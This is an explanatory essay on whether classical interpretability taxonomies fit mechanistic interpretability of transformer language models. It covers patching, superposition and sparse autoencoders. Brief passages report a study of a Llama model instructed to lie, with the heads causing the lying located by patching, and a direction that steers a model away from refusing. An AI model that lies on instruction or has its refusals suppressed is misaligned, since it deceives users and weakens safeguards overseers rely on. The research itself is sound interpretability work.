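# Do classical interpretability textbook frameworks fit transformer language models?

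## The textbook taxonomy and the claims of mechanistic research

Interpretability research aims to make trained machine learning models understandable to people. Much of it was developed for models that take one row of a table and return one number, such as the value of a house, the risk of a disease or the demand for rental bikes. The textbook taxonomy classifies interpretability methods as intrinsic or post-hoc, local or global, and model-agnostic or model-specific.

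Since about 2020, a separate body of work called mechanistic interpretability has developed around neural networks, especially transformer language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its researchers explain a network's behaviour by the representations and computations inside it, and where they can, they test their explanations by intervening on the network. They claim that certain features, circuits and algorithms exist inside the model and produce its behaviour. Whether the three distinctions can accommodate these claims depends on what the distinctions mean and exactly what the researchers claim.

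### Three distinctions and a table of bike rentals

Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* contains the best-known statement of the taxonomy. Instructors use the book in their classes, and by Molnar's account researchers have cited it thousands of times. In the *Introduction*, he advises newcomers to read the chapter on methods early so that they have a "map" for placing every method they meet later.

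The book uses two datasets throughout, and both are tables. One, which Molnar presents in *Data and Models*, records how many bikes people rented each day from a company in Washington, D.C., along with the weather and the season. Molnar fits a linear regression to several input features (the quantities that a model receives, here columns), including temperature, season, and whether the day is a working day. A linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With the other inputs unchanged, one more degree Celsius raises the predicted count by 110.7 bikes, a spring day gets 899.3 more than a winter day, and a working day gets 124.9 more than a non-working day.

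In an earlier edition, on a page titled *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, Molnar separates intrinsic from post-hoc interpretability by how people come to understand the model. Intrinsic interpretability comes from restricting the model's complexity. Anyone can read the 110.7 off the regression because its form allows nothing more complicated. Post-hoc interpretability comes from a method applied after training. Suppose a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, predicts the bike counts better. It has no single weight for temperature, but an analyst can shuffle the temperature values across days and measure how much worse the predictions become. This method, permutation feature importance, works just as well on the linear regression. The two terms can therefore apply at once, since "intrinsic" describes a model and "post-hoc" describes a method.

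Local methods explain one prediction, while global methods explain the behaviour of the entire model. For a single working day in April, the analyst might vary the temperature, hold everything else fixed and plot how the predicted count changes. Molnar calls this local method a ceteris paribus plot. Permutation importance uses all the days in the data and is global.

Model-agnostic methods work on any model because they use only its inputs and outputs. On the earlier page, Molnar says that "by definition" they cannot access the model's weights or structure. Model-specific methods work only for certain classes of model. Interpreting regression weights is model-specific, for example, because a random forest has no such weights.

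| What the analyst does | Intrinsic or post-hoc | Local or global | Agnostic or specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the temperature weight in the linear regression | Intrinsic | Global | Specific |
| Shuffles the temperature column and measures the added error | Post-hoc | Global | Agnostic |
| Varies the temperature of one day and plots the prediction | Post-hoc | Local | Agnostic |
| Sums the error reduction from every split on temperature in a random forest | Post-hoc | Global | Specific |

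"Global" has more than one meaning here. On a companion page, *Scope of Interpretability*, Molnar distinguishes understanding a whole model at once from understanding its parts, and he doubts that people can do much of the former. Nobody, he argues, can picture the surface that a linear model with five inputs describes. People look at single weights instead, and these mislead when inputs are correlated. In the bike regression, for example, summer adds only 138.2 bikes over winter, with a standard error of 161.7, presumably because the temperature weight has already absorbed most of the summer effect.

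Molnar also allows for explaining a group of predictions, such as those for all rainy Sundays, which falls between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model. An analyst can either apply a global method to the group as if it were the complete dataset, or explain each day's prediction separately and pool the results.

### What changed in the third edition

On the earlier page, Molnar treats the distinctions as separate questions that a reader can ask of any method. He also sorts methods there by what they return: a summary number for each input feature, a plot, a data point, a simpler model that imitates the original, or the model's internals. He adds that methods that return internals are model-specific by definition.

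The third edition, which Molnar announced in March 2025 in his newsletter *Mindful Modeler*, has a new chapter, *Methods Overview*, that arranges the previously separate questions in a tree. The first split is between interpretability by design (the new name for intrinsic) and post-hoc interpretability. Post-hoc methods split into model-agnostic and model-specific, and only the model-agnostic methods split further, into local and global.

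Molnar's taxonomy therefore doesn't classify model-specific methods as local or global. In the last row of the table above, the labels "post-hoc" and "specific" still apply, but "global" does not. Every method in the book's part on neural networks also lacks a local or global label, although Molnar describes several of them in enough detail to assign one. He introduces saliency maps by asking how each pixel contributed "to a particular prediction", which is clearly local, whereas learned features concern what the whole network has picked up in training. He may have divided only the model-agnostic methods because the book is mostly about them and no other branch had enough methods to need dividing. But a student who relies on the chapter's taxonomy will find no category for a global claim about the inside of a network.

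The meaning of "global" has also shifted. It used to refer to the behaviour of the entire model. In the new chapter, global methods describe how input features affect predictions on average across a dataset, which is narrower. That average depends on the dataset, for example on the mix of weather in the days it covers, and someone could know it exactly without knowing anything about how the model computes its predictions.

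For models that are interpretable by design, Molnar now uses a different scale of scope, in which the entire model, parts of it, or only its individual predictions are interpretable. He would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees, if he used the term at all.

Molnar does not claim that the categories are strict. The chapter closes with cases that straddle them, and one applies to the bike example. A day's temperature times its weight, minus the average of that product over the data, is the temperature's Shapley value, which textbooks normally classify under model-agnostic methods. If the average temperature were 15 degrees, the value for a day at 20 degrees would be 110.7 × 5, or about 554 bikes. The analyst calculates this number by reading a weight, which is model-specific, but model-agnostic software would return the same number. Molnar advises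 accepting the fuzziness and mixing approaches freely. That is sensible for a practitioner choosing a tool, but less helpful to a student who wants to know what a result means.

### Inside a transformer language model

A language model receives text and returns a score for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands or more. To generate text, a program uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a hundred-token reply takes a hundred predictions.

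The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. It then keeps one running vector at each position in the text, and every layer reads from these vectors and adds to them. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. The numbers the model computes along the way, in the residual stream or elsewhere, are its activations.

Attention heads and feed-forward layers, or MLPs, add to the running vector. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three shorter vectors from the running vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. It then multiplies this average by a matrix and adds the result to the running vector at the current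 position. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. They expand the running vector into a much larger set of numbers, the neurons, apply a simple nonlinear function to each (the original transformer set negative values to zero), and compress the result back to the original size.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole of layer n in one line, with h for the running vectors:

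hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁) + MLPₙ(h′ₙ), where h′ₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Attnₙ(hₙ₋₁)

Applying this layer after layer gives a sum: the vector at any depth equals the token's embedding plus everything that the attention heads and feed-forward layers have added so far. At the end a last matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a further function turns the logits into probabilities. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors. For any fixed input, researchers can treat it approximately as one more multiplication.)

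The sum resembles the bike regression and is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of analysis. A researcher can ask how much a certain head added to the logit for "Paris", much as an analyst asks how much the temperature added to the bike count. But unlike a regression term, which depends on one named column, a transformer term depends on everything that earlier layers added. Nobody has named the transformer's terms in advance either, so the research problem is to find out what a head's contribution means.

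### Ablation and activation patching

Looking at activations can show that something inside the model correlates with a behaviour. To test whether it causes the behaviour, researchers change it and observe the output. Two such interventions are common in the field, and a small example with invented numbers illustrates both.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher gives a model the text "The capital of France is" and subtracts the logit for "Rome" from the logit for "Paris". The difference is +4. With "Italy" in place of "France", it is −4. The researcher suspects that one attention head brings the information about the country to the last position, where the model produces the answer.

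Ablation removes the head's contribution. The researcher runs the France text again, sets the head's output at the last position to zero, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the difference falls from +4 to +1, the head mattered for this answer. If it stays at +4, either the head did not matter or another component made up for the loss.

Activation patching replaces the contribution instead. The researcher saves the head's output from the France run and inserts it at the same place while running the Italy text. If the difference rises from −4 to +2, the replacement has closed six points of the eight-point gap between the two runs. The effect is twice that of the ablation because patching removes a push towards Rome and also adds one towards Paris.

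Patching has the advantage of isolating the country, because the two texts share their grammar, their length and the request for a capital. Zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero, removes everything the head contributes, including any constant amount that it adds on every text and that later layers may need. The damage may then come from putting the network in a state it never enters in normal use. Researchers therefore often substitute the head's average output, which is called mean ablation. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, still consider both methods ad hoc and "neither universal nor scalable". They point to causal scrubbing as a more careful alternative, which takes the replacement activations from other, randomly sampled inputs.

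The same survey describes an experiment in which Campbell and colleagues (2023) instructed a Llama model to lie about true and false statements. They trained linear classifiers on the outputs of its attention heads to find which heads separated truth from falsehood, then patched in activations from runs in which the model answered honestly. They used the resulting changes in its answers to identify multiple heads, across five layers, that helped cause the lying. The classifiers alone could only have shown where information about truth was available.

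Patching resembles permutation importance. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar gives a common recipe for model-agnostic methods: sample some data, intervene on it, collect the predictions and aggregate them. Patching follows nearly the same steps, but the researcher intervenes inside the model and so learns about a component rather than an input column.

### Features, circuits and algorithms

Researchers make mechanistic claims at three grains, and each commits them to more than the one before.

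The smallest claim concerns an internal feature, a property that the model represents in its activations. A vector of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and researchers often take an internal feature to be a direction in that space, that is, a fixed mixture of the thousand numbers. Barez and colleagues count a structure in activation space as a feature of a concept only if its activation predicts that the concept is present and it is also causally relevant. For a feature of the colour blue, the activation should be high where the text concerns blue and low elsewhere, and turning it up or down should move the output towards or away from blue things. Directions have largely replaced single neurons as the unit of study because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers commonly attribute this to superposition, in which a layer represents more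 features than it has dimensions.

Even a feature that passes both tests supports only a modest conclusion. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show that the direction is the only or complete way the model represents refusal. A claim that a model has a feature also does not explain how the model computes the feature or what later layers do with it.

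A model's computations can be represented as a graph, with components or internal features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph that researchers claim carries out a task. The claim covers the edges as well as the nodes, for example that certain attention heads matter because the output of one feeds into another. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's performance on a dataset of similar questions. Others trace how internal features combine to produce the answer to a single prompt.

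An algorithm is the most ambitious of the three, because it specifies the procedure that the parts carry out. The standard example is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on such sums and worked out from its weights how it gets the answers. It represents each number by sines and cosines, as if by the position of a clock hand, and it combines the two numbers with a rule from school trigonometry:

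cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is a frequency that makes the hand return to its starting point after a full turn of the clock. The logit for each possible answer c grows with cos w(a + b − c), which peaks when c is the correct sum. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results, so the correct answer stands out.

No study of inputs and outputs alone could have established this. A network that had memorised every sum, or one that used a different formula, would give the same answers on every pair of numbers. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on the same kind of task can learn different procedures. A claim about a model's algorithm can therefore be false even when it correctly predicts every output. Researchers say that an explanation has fidelity if its predictions match the model's outputs,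 and faithfulness if it matches the process that produced them. Permutation importance makes no claim about the process, so it cannot be wrong in this way.

Published work does not always distinguish the three grains. Barez and colleagues complain that papers under the same heading support quite different conclusions, and argue that changing a behaviour with an intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it.

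### Four uses of the word "mechanistic"

Part of the confusion lies in the name of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses.

In the narrow technical use, research is mechanistic if it explains a network through its causal mechanisms, the functions by which some variables inside the network determine others. This excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs and studies of internals that find only correlations. The broad technical use covers any research, causal or not, that describes a model's internals, whether weights or activations. In the narrow cultural use, research is mechanistic if it comes from a particular community, which formed largely around concerns about AI safety and for years shared most of its findings on blogs and forums. The broad cultural use covers interpretability research in general, especially on language models.

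Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image classifiers. He has said that he wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which mark the pixels that matter most to an output. When his colleagues and followers turned to language models, other researchers had already been studying neurons, attention and internal representations in that field for years, so the term came to mark mostly a difference in community rather than method. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular guide by Neel Nanda that counted activation patching as mechanistic but left out the paper he credited with the technique. Mechanistic researchers have since adopted saliency methods too.

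A taxonomy of methods can only include the technical senses of "mechanistic", since membership in a community is not a property of a method. The choice between the broad and narrow technical senses also changes which methods the taxonomy must place. For example, a probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to see whether they encode something, such as the grammatical role of a word. It is mechanistic in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. Barez and colleagues use the narrow sense. They require an analysis to engage with the model's internals and to establish causal claims by intervening, so they count a probe as mechanistic only when someone uses the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. Some researchers want a stricter rule that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most of the field's early work,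 including its much-cited account of how a model continues a repeated sequence, which covers only part of the path.

### Where the field has been placed

Zhao and colleagues classify mechanistic interpretability by the textbook distinctions. They call it global because it aims to understand whole networks, whereas much earlier work explained single predictions. They call it post-hoc because researchers analyse existing models rather than trying to build transformers that are interpretable by design. They call it model-specific, in contrast to model-agnostic methods such as LIME and SHAP. They add a fourth label, white-box, because the work requires direct access to parameters and activations.

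All four labels are partly apt, but they match Molnar's terms less closely than the shared vocabulary suggests. "Global" here means comprehending the model as a whole, not averaging over a dataset. Molnar considered such comprehension hard to achieve even for a regression with five inputs. The label also describes a goal better than a result, since Zhao and colleagues themselves estimate that researchers can explain much less than a third of the parameters in a large language model. It also fits poorly with circuits that researchers trace for a single prompt.

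The meaning of "model-specific" has also changed. Molnar uses it for methods that work only on certain classes of model, such as neural networks. Zhao and colleagues write of designs tailor-made for each individual language model. This restriction is far tighter, and it is doubtful because ablation and patching carry over from one transformer to the next with little change. The findings, such as a particular head, direction or circuit, carry over less easily. The white-box label adds nothing to Molnar's earlier definitions, under which any method that returns a model's internals is already model-specific.

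Zhao and colleagues apply "post-hoc", which seems the safest of the four labels, to only part of the research in their survey. They use it for the chapters on trained models, in contrast to the chapter on how abilities develop during training, which includes the clock arithmetic.

In *Methods Overview*, Molnar's example of a model-specific post-hoc method is analyzing the features a neural network has learned. Much mechanistic work on transformers falls into the same category, along with Gini importance for random forests and odds ratios for logistic regression. The 2025 taxonomy tree does not divide this category further, so a correlation between one neuron and one topic gets the same label as a tested account of the algorithm a network runs.

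## Features: columns of a table and directions inside a model

The definitions behind the textbook taxonomy assume that a model has a list of input features and that people know what each one means. The definitions of model-agnostic and global methods, for example, both refer to these features. In *ml definitions*, a manuscript page from an earlier edition of his textbook, Molnar defines a feature as a column of the dataset. He says he assumes throughout the book that features are easy to understand, like the temperature on a given day, and admits that this is a big assumption.

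### Columns and tokens

The bike data satisfies this condition. In *Data and Models*, Molnar lists temperature in degrees Celsius, relative humidity as a percentage from 0 to 100, and wind speed in kilometres per hour. People defined these columns before anyone trained a model, and each column means the same thing in all 728 rows. Molnar could also use these meanings to catch an error. He dropped one day with a recorded humidity of 0, presumably because outdoor air is never completely dry.

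A token has no unit or range. The model receives it as a number in the vocabulary, but the numbering is arbitrary, so token 5,001 does not represent a larger quantity than token 5,000. A token's meaning also depends on the surrounding text, as with "bank", which can refer to a financial institution or the side of a river. Texts differ in length, and the fifth token of one text does not correspond to the fifth token of another, so permutation importance has no column to shuffle.

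An analyst can still take a single text and remove a token from it. But deleting "France" from "The capital of France is" leaves "The capital of is", which is ungrammatical and unlike most of the model's training text. The change in the output then reflects both the loss of "France" and the broken sentence. Replacing "France" with "Italy", as in the patching example, avoids this problem, but the result then compares France with Italy, and a different replacement would give a different result. Methods that divide an output into additive token scores also depend on how the token is removed or replaced.

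Tables have a milder form of the same problem. In the bike data, temperature has a correlation of 0.60 with the number of rentals two days earlier, so shuffling the temperatures produces hot days that follow the low rentals of a cold spell. But every column still holds a valid value, and the analyst knows which quantity changed. With text, the analyst can group tokens into words or phrases, much as *Methods Overview* allows explanations in terms of image patches instead of pixels. The analyst then decides what counts as an input feature.

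The closest equivalents of a temperature column in a language model are its internal features, where mechanistic researchers look for meaningful quantities. The embedding of "bank" is the same in every text, but attention heads add information from the surrounding words, so the vector at that position in later layers can differ between a riverbank and a financial institution.

### More internal features than dimensions

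Researchers who take internal features to be directions usually also assume that an activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum of these directions, written φ:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The weight α is the strength of a feature on the current input. A researcher reads it out by taking the dot product of h and φ, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot product equals α exactly if all the feature directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other. But a space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand perpendicular directions.

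This picture is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite counterexamples such as the clock arithmetic network, which needs two dimensions to represent a number's position on the circle. They also stress that a model may represent concepts that people have no word for.

Under superposition, there are more internal features than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Their directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart:

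φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If three features are represented by unit vectors 120° apart, the dot product of any two vectors is cos 120°, or −0.5, so each active feature subtracts half its strength from the read-outs of the other two.

| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation vector | Read-outs | After a rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
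| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A rectifier sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With one active feature, it removes both false read-outs, and the answer is perfect. With two, it removes the −1, but the active features still register at half their true strength, which the rectifier cannot correct because those numbers are positive. When all three features are active, they cancel out, and the vector is the same as if none were. The rectifier can also remove a feature that is active. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, the read-out for feature 2 is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the rectifier sets to zero.

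Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. This condition is plausible for language, since most topics are absent from most texts. Larger spaces also help, because a space with a thousand dimensions has room for far more than a thousand almost perpendicular directions, and two such directions interfere much less than the pair in the example.

The example also shows why single neurons can be hard to interpret. If each of the two coordinates is a neuron, the first takes the value 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three features. But Barez and colleagues warn that such neurons do not prove superposition. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that neurons can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

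### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real model, unlike in the example, nobody knows the directions or how many there are. Researchers commonly search for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on activations from one place in the model.

The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, one for each unit of the autoencoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

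ReLU is the rectifier from the example, and W_enc and b_enc are weights that the autoencoder learns. After training, nearly all the entries of z are zero for any given token, which makes z a sparse code. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction that belongs to one unit. The decoder multiplies each direction by the unit's activation and adds up the results, together with a constant. If the autoencoder has found the model's internal features, these columns are the φ's. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

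L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its copy. The second penalises the total activation, and the researcher chooses λ to set how heavily the penalty counts. Penalising the number of active units would be more direct, but that number provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers also fix the decoder directions at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions, without making the code sparser.

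In the example with three features, strengths of (1, 1, 0) produce the vector (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of (2, 2, 1) produce the same vector, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. The penalty is 2λ for the first code and 5λ for the second, so the loss is lower for the first, which is sparser and has the full strengths that the simple read-outs had halved. An encoder with one multiplication and one rectifier only approximates the best code. Older dictionary-learning methods search for the best code separately for each vector, which is too slow for large language models.

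The penalty also reduces the activations of units that should be active. Several variants avoid this. A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each unit.

The directions that training produces have no names, so researchers label a unit by collecting the texts that activate it most and having a person or, increasingly, a language model describe what those texts have in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested such descriptions on 100 texts that activated the unit and 100 that did not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the descriptions for autoencoders with about 32,000 units scored 0.72 on average. A temperature column has its meaning before training starts, whereas a unit gets its label after training, from an interpreter that makes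 mistakes. Good labels are also weak evidence of what the language model has learned, since units can score high even when the model has random weights.

### How much the units depend on the method

If sparse autoencoders uncover a model's own features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on identical data in identical order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired units from different runs and counted a pair as shared if the two units' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

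Two runs on Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their units. On Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units per autoencoder, two runs shared only 30%. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's units appeared in no other run. Some of these units looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, but its closest match in another run had a similarity of 0.10.

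Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison with 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The difference from the earlier results may come from the model, the smaller autoencoders (16,384 units) or the looser matching rule, which considers only decoder directions. About 52% of units reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable units only to around 8%, where it levelled off.

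The unstable units seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted a random set of stable units and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for how rarely those are active. Deleting the unstable units barely changed the reconstruction or the model's next-token predictions, whereas deleting the stable ones did much more damage. Labels for unstable units also mention substrings more often (38.9%, against 11.3% for stable units).

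The results also depend on the type of autoencoder and on how many units it may use for each token. The comparison below uses the same GPT-2 layer. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Autoencoder | Active units per token | Variance explained | Stable units | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
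| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The original design, which penalizes total activation, is by far the most reproducible, but it misses about a sixth of the variation. As k grows, TopK autoencoders capture more of the variation, but their units become less stable. Even the autoencoders in the table that capture the most variation miss almost 10% of it. A list of a model's internal features taken from such an autoencoder therefore omits whatever the model represents in the remainder.

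The researcher also chooses the number of units, which affects how finely the autoencoder divides concepts. A unit in a small autoencoder may respond to "bank" in every sense, while a larger autoencoder may have separate units for investment banks and river banks. This is called feature splitting. It can be an improvement, but Barez and colleagues note that the new units may only detect particular tokens. Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their units across runs, so adding units does not make the runs agree more.

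Feature absorption is more troublesome because it makes labels wrong. A unit that seems to represent "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a unit for that word has taken over part of its direction. This happens because merging the directions lowers the loss. Suppose that "short" involves two perpendicular directions, one for the initial letter and one for the word, each at strength 1. Two separate units incur a penalty of 2λ. One unit that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Anyone who uses the "starts with S" unit as a detector will then miss the word.

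### Discovered or imposed?

The bike model clearly has a temperature input, since someone chose to record temperature and the model receives it. To say that a model has an internal feature, however, is to make an empirical claim, and researchers disagree about what kind of claim it is.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that researchers discover internal features. They describe these features as "unseen entities that we must posit and discover", like subatomic particles. On their view, a network that performs well on new data has learned structure from its training data, and that structure exists whether or not anyone finds it. They do not assume that internal features take the form that sparse autoencoders look for, so unstable autoencoders would not refute their view.

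Paulo and Belrose draw nearly the opposite lesson, treating the units of a sparse autoencoder as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses. The loss has many local optima, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Paulo and Belrose suggest thinking of the task as dividing activation space into useful categories, which researchers can then subdivide.

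Features can be real even when autoencoders don't find them consistently. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial activations built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty directions were spread over the whole space, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With 20 directions in one plane, many different combinations give the same vector, as (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) did in the example with three directions.

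Something similar may happen in GPT-2. Its unstable units differ from run to run, but together they occupy much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space each time. The researchers note that this mechanism may not account for every unstable unit.

Agreement between runs does not prove that the autoencoders discovered the features, either. All the runs use the same loss, which favours sparse codes, so they could all produce the same artefact of that bias. The most reproducible autoencoders in the table above also reconstruct the activations worst.

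Researchers have better grounds for claiming that GPT-2 represents something in a certain subspace of its activations than for claiming that one particular unit within that subspace is the model's own feature. The unit may be only a convention for describing the subspace, like describing a place by its distance north and east of the town hall. For the stable half of the units, it is at least a reasonable hypothesis that they are the model's own features, and researchers can test this by intervening on the model.

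A related problem in the textbooks is the Rashomon effect, in which several models predict equally well but lead to different interpretations. With sparse autoencoders, different interpretations arise even though there is only one model.

### Learned features in the textbook

A defender of the textbook could object that it has long covered more than input features. *Methods Overview* states that neural networks learn features and concepts in their hidden layers, and Molnar's book has chapters on both. The chapter *Learned Features* presents feature visualisation, which searches for the image that most strongly activates a neuron or a channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image). It also presents Network Dissection, which compares the areas of an image where a channel is active with areas that people have labelled, for example as dog or skyscraper.

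*Detecting Concepts* goes further and centres on TCAV, a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). The user picks a concept, and TCAV finds a direction for it in the network's activations. It then uses a directional derivative to measure how sensitive the prediction is to movement along that direction. The direction is an internal feature in nearly the same sense as in mechanistic interpretability.

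The objection is right about the book's contents. But *Learned Features* mostly covers the search for concepts in individual neurons and channels, and Molnar presents the idea that each learns a separate concept as a hypothesis. He reports mixed results. In one layer of an image classifier, 193 of 512 channels matched no human concept, while 91 detected dogs. When researchers replaced a layer's channels with rotated mixtures, fewer of the mixtures matched a concept than the original channels had, although the network performed as well as before. Molnar concludes that there is no need to investigate random directions.

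That conclusion is sound for random mixtures in image networks, but it doesn't extend to directions that a method selects because they give a sparse code. It also doesn't carry over easily to the residual stream of a transformer, where no operation singles out the individual neurons' axes, as Barez and colleagues explain. Molnar discusses text only briefly, and for an older kind of network, in which one neuron switched on at an opening bracket and off at the closing one.

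TCAV does work with directions, but the user has to think of the concept first. It could confirm that a language model represents legal citations, but it would not find a unit for abbreviated country names within them unless someone thought to test for it. Sparse autoencoders can find such a unit because they learn features from the activations, and people name the features afterwards. However, they have the instability described above.

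Neither chapter changes the definitions in the textbook taxonomy, which still refer to input features. A student could substitute internal features in Molnar's definition of a global method and ask about their average effects, a sensible question that researchers do ask. But the analyst may then be wrong about the list of features as well as their effects, because the list is itself a finding, whereas the columns of the bike data are given.

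## Model-agnostic and model-specific methods

Molnar defines model-agnostic methods by the information they use (inputs and outputs), but model-specific methods by the models they work on (certain classes). These criteria agree for the methods in the bike example, where methods that use only predictions run on any model and methods that use a model's structure run only on models with that structure. Activation patching fits neither definition, because it uses much more than inputs and outputs but works on almost any neural network.

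### Three questions in one distinction

The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods combines three questions. The first is what an analyst needs from the model, such as its predictions, its weights or the ability to change its activations. The second is which models the method works on. The third is whether the result describes the function that links inputs to outputs or the process that computes it.

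| Method | Access | Range | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Predictions | Any model of a table | Function |
| Summed error reductions from splits | Structure of the trees | Tree-based models | Process |
| Gradient of the bike count with respect to temperature | Weights | Models with smooth outputs | Function |
| Activation patching | Activations and the means to replace them | Almost any neural network | Process |

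The gradient is the slope of the prediction as the temperature changes. Software normally calculates it from the weights, but two networks that predict the same count at every temperature also have the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient describes the function rather than the particular weights.

Patching can be applied to different kinds of models, even though it needs access to their internals. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of patching on 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, and on six GPT-2-style transformers.

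Access also comes in degrees. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each token of a prompt by how much it raises the probability of the model's response:

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token left open) ]

Leaving a token open means averaging over every possible replacement in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives it based on the rest of the prompt. This avoids arbitrarily choosing "Italy" to replace "France". If "Paris" had a probability of 0.9 with "France" in the prompt and 0.03 with the country left open, "France" would score log 30, or about 3.4.

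The researchers call this method model-agnostic. It needs no weights or activations, but it needs next-token probabilities, which are easy to get from a model that runs locally and harder to get through a chatbot. The researchers also state explicitly that their scores concern the distribution of text, not the "model decision process".

### The argument from equal functions

The subject of a result matters because of a simple argument about what inputs and outputs can prove.

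1. If two models return the same output for every input, a method that uses only inputs and outputs explains them identically.
2. Two such models can run different algorithms.
3. Some claims about the algorithm are then true of one model and false of the other.
4. A method that uses only inputs and outputs therefore cannot establish such a claim, because it would support the claim just as strongly for the model of which it is false.

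Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. One starts at zero and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. The other multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. They return the same answer for every n, so any plot or importance score that an analyst calculates from their answers will also be the same. An analyst who could read the programs' memory could tell them apart from a single run. For n = 4, the first program holds 1, 3, 6 and 10 in turn, while the second holds 20 and then 10.

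He et al. make the argument exact for noisy systems. They define an information distance D, the evidence that one trial of the best available experiment provides against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. A test that always confirms a true claim, and confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average, so no number of trials is enough when D is zero.

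They also construct two systems for which this happens. One is a recurrent network of four noisy units, and the other is a chain in which information only moves forward. For any given input, both systems have exactly the same probability of producing each output after a fixed delay. But they differ in how far their parts work as a whole, which is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain on a measure from consciousness research. Setting inputs and reading outputs at that delay gives no evidence about this difference. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials.

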